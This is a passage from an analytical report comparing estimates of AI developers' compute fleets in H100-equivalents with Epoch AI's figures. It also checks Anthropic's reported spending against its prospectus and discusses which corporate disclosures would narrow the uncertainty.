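| | Dean (H100e) | Epoch AI (H100e) | Epoch AI's 90% range | Dean compared with Epoch AI |
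|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 8.5 million | 6.7 million | – | 27% higher |
| Google | 1.8 million | 1.36 million | 1.09–1.71 million | 31% higher |
| Meta | 1.1 million | 829,000 | 658,000–1.05 million | 33% higher |
| OpenAI | 460,000 | 384,000 | 276,000–485,000 | 20% higher |
| Anthropic | 360,000 | 209,000 | 145,000–298,000 | 72% higher |
| xAI | 200,000 | 203,000 | 171,000–237,000 | 1% lower |

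Epoch AI's figures are estimates too, so a difference doesn't prove that Dean was wrong. Dean based his OpenAI estimate on reports of the company's costs. Epoch AI's alternative estimate, based on cloud spending, is higher. The xAI figures agree because the company had announced how many chips it was installing.

Most of Dean's other figures are too high by a similar proportion, so his shares of the world total are more accurate than his chip counts. He estimated that OpenAI had 5.4% of the world's chips, compared with 5.7% based on Epoch AI's numbers. For Google, his estimate was 21%, compared with 20%.

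Anthropic is the exception. Dean attributed much of its fleet to a cluster of 400,000 Trainium2 chips that Amazon had recently added. Those chips are equivalent to about 263,000 H100s, which is more than Epoch AI's estimate of all the computing power Anthropic used. Dean probably counted the cluster before most of it was running.

Anthropic's later accounts support the lower figure. According to Tom's Hardware, the company spent $2.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2025, an annual rate of $4.66 billion. If it had already been renting 360,000 H100e, it would have paid at most $1.48 an hour for each, just below the range Epoch AI considers plausible for 2024. The price would have had to be even lower because Anthropic's fleet was growing during those months.

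Dean's projections for 2025 were further off. He expected xAI to add 1.3 million H100e, based on its announcement that it would spend around $30 billion on AI servers, but xAI's Colossus sites grew by only about 390,000. He expected Google to add 2.2 million, but Epoch AI now estimates that it added 3.6 million. Errors in opposite directions like these offset each other in a worldwide total, which helps explain why Dean's total for the end of 2025 was only 10% too low.

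Epoch AI is least confident in its Trainium estimates, which also had the largest known correction, a cut of more than 40% after Amazon disclosed its numbers. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) for its sales data also describes a programming error that made the model's Nvidia chip prices too high and its chip counts too low. Fixing the error would have pushed estimated Hopper sales above Nvidia's own total, so the researchers raised the model's Hopper prices, which left the count almost unchanged.

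### Spending reports against Anthropic's prospectus

The press reported that Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025. Anthropic's prospectus gives $7.33 billion for compute and infrastructure, 8% more, though "infrastructure" may include costs besides cloud rent. Epoch AI had allowed for an error of 20% in either direction, so the prospectus figure falls well within its range.

The prospectus also helps explain why Anthropic's cloud bill for 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's when the leaked memo put its electricity capacity at about three quarters of OpenAI's. The half-year figures show that Anthropic's spending rose from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 to $5.0 billion in the second and $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. By the end of 2025 it was therefore spending at a rate of roughly $13 billion a year, about 54% of OpenAI's rate of $24 billion.

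Cheaper chips could explain the rest of the gap. If Anthropic had 1.19 million H100e, $13 billion a year comes to about $1.25 per H100e-hour. OpenAI's $24 billion a year, spread over the 1.74 million H100e estimated from its electricity, comes to about $1.57. Anthropic would then be paying about a fifth less than OpenAI, which is plausible for a fleet with so many Trainium chips. At OpenAI's price, Anthropic could have afforded only about 940,000 H100e, which is in the lower part of Epoch AI's range.

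Reports about Anthropic's future spending were further off. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026), Reuters reported in September that Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade, and MarketWatch estimated up to $807 billion in October. Anthropic had blacked out the total in its first public filing, but a week later it disclosed commitments of $895.4 billion. The earlier figures were 42% and 10% lower, partly because the totals include different things. MarketWatch counted some potential spending, and Reuters relied on an earlier, confidential version of the prospectus.

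### The disclosures that would help most

A developer could remove most of the uncertainty about a run by publishing its chip-hours, the type of chip and the number of days. Outsiders could then work out the number of chips without knowing the compute, the precision or the utilisation. The uncertainty in both the share and the rent would fall from a factor of 2.3 to 1.5, because only the world's stock or the rental price would still be uncertain. For Grok 4, these figures would also show whether xAI used the 246 million H100-hours that Epoch AI estimates or something closer to the 351 million we calculated for Run A.

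Knowing how developers divide their fleets would help more in judging who could carry out the next large run. Google could narrow the range for DeepMind considerably by disclosing what percentage of its running chips DeepMind uses. Epoch AI's estimate for DeepMind is uncertain by a factor of about 1.6 in either direction, but its estimate of all Google's running chips is uncertain by a factor of only 1.3. Anthropic's prospectus describes its finances in detail, but Tom's Hardware notes that it doesn't give the company's capacity in gigawatts or the shares of the different chip types.

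Electricity figures are hard to interpret unless the company explains what they measure. Epoch AI allows a 10% chance that OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts include cooling and other building loads, in which case the power for IT equipment would be 10% to 40% lower. OpenAI could resolve this uncertainty by stating what the figure covers.

If Nvidia again published its compute and networking revenue separately, along with the number of chips sold in each generation, analysts could count the world's chips more reliably and would notice sooner if prices or the product mix had changed. For Run A, however, even an exact figure for the world's stock of running chips would only lower the factor from 2.3 to 2.1.
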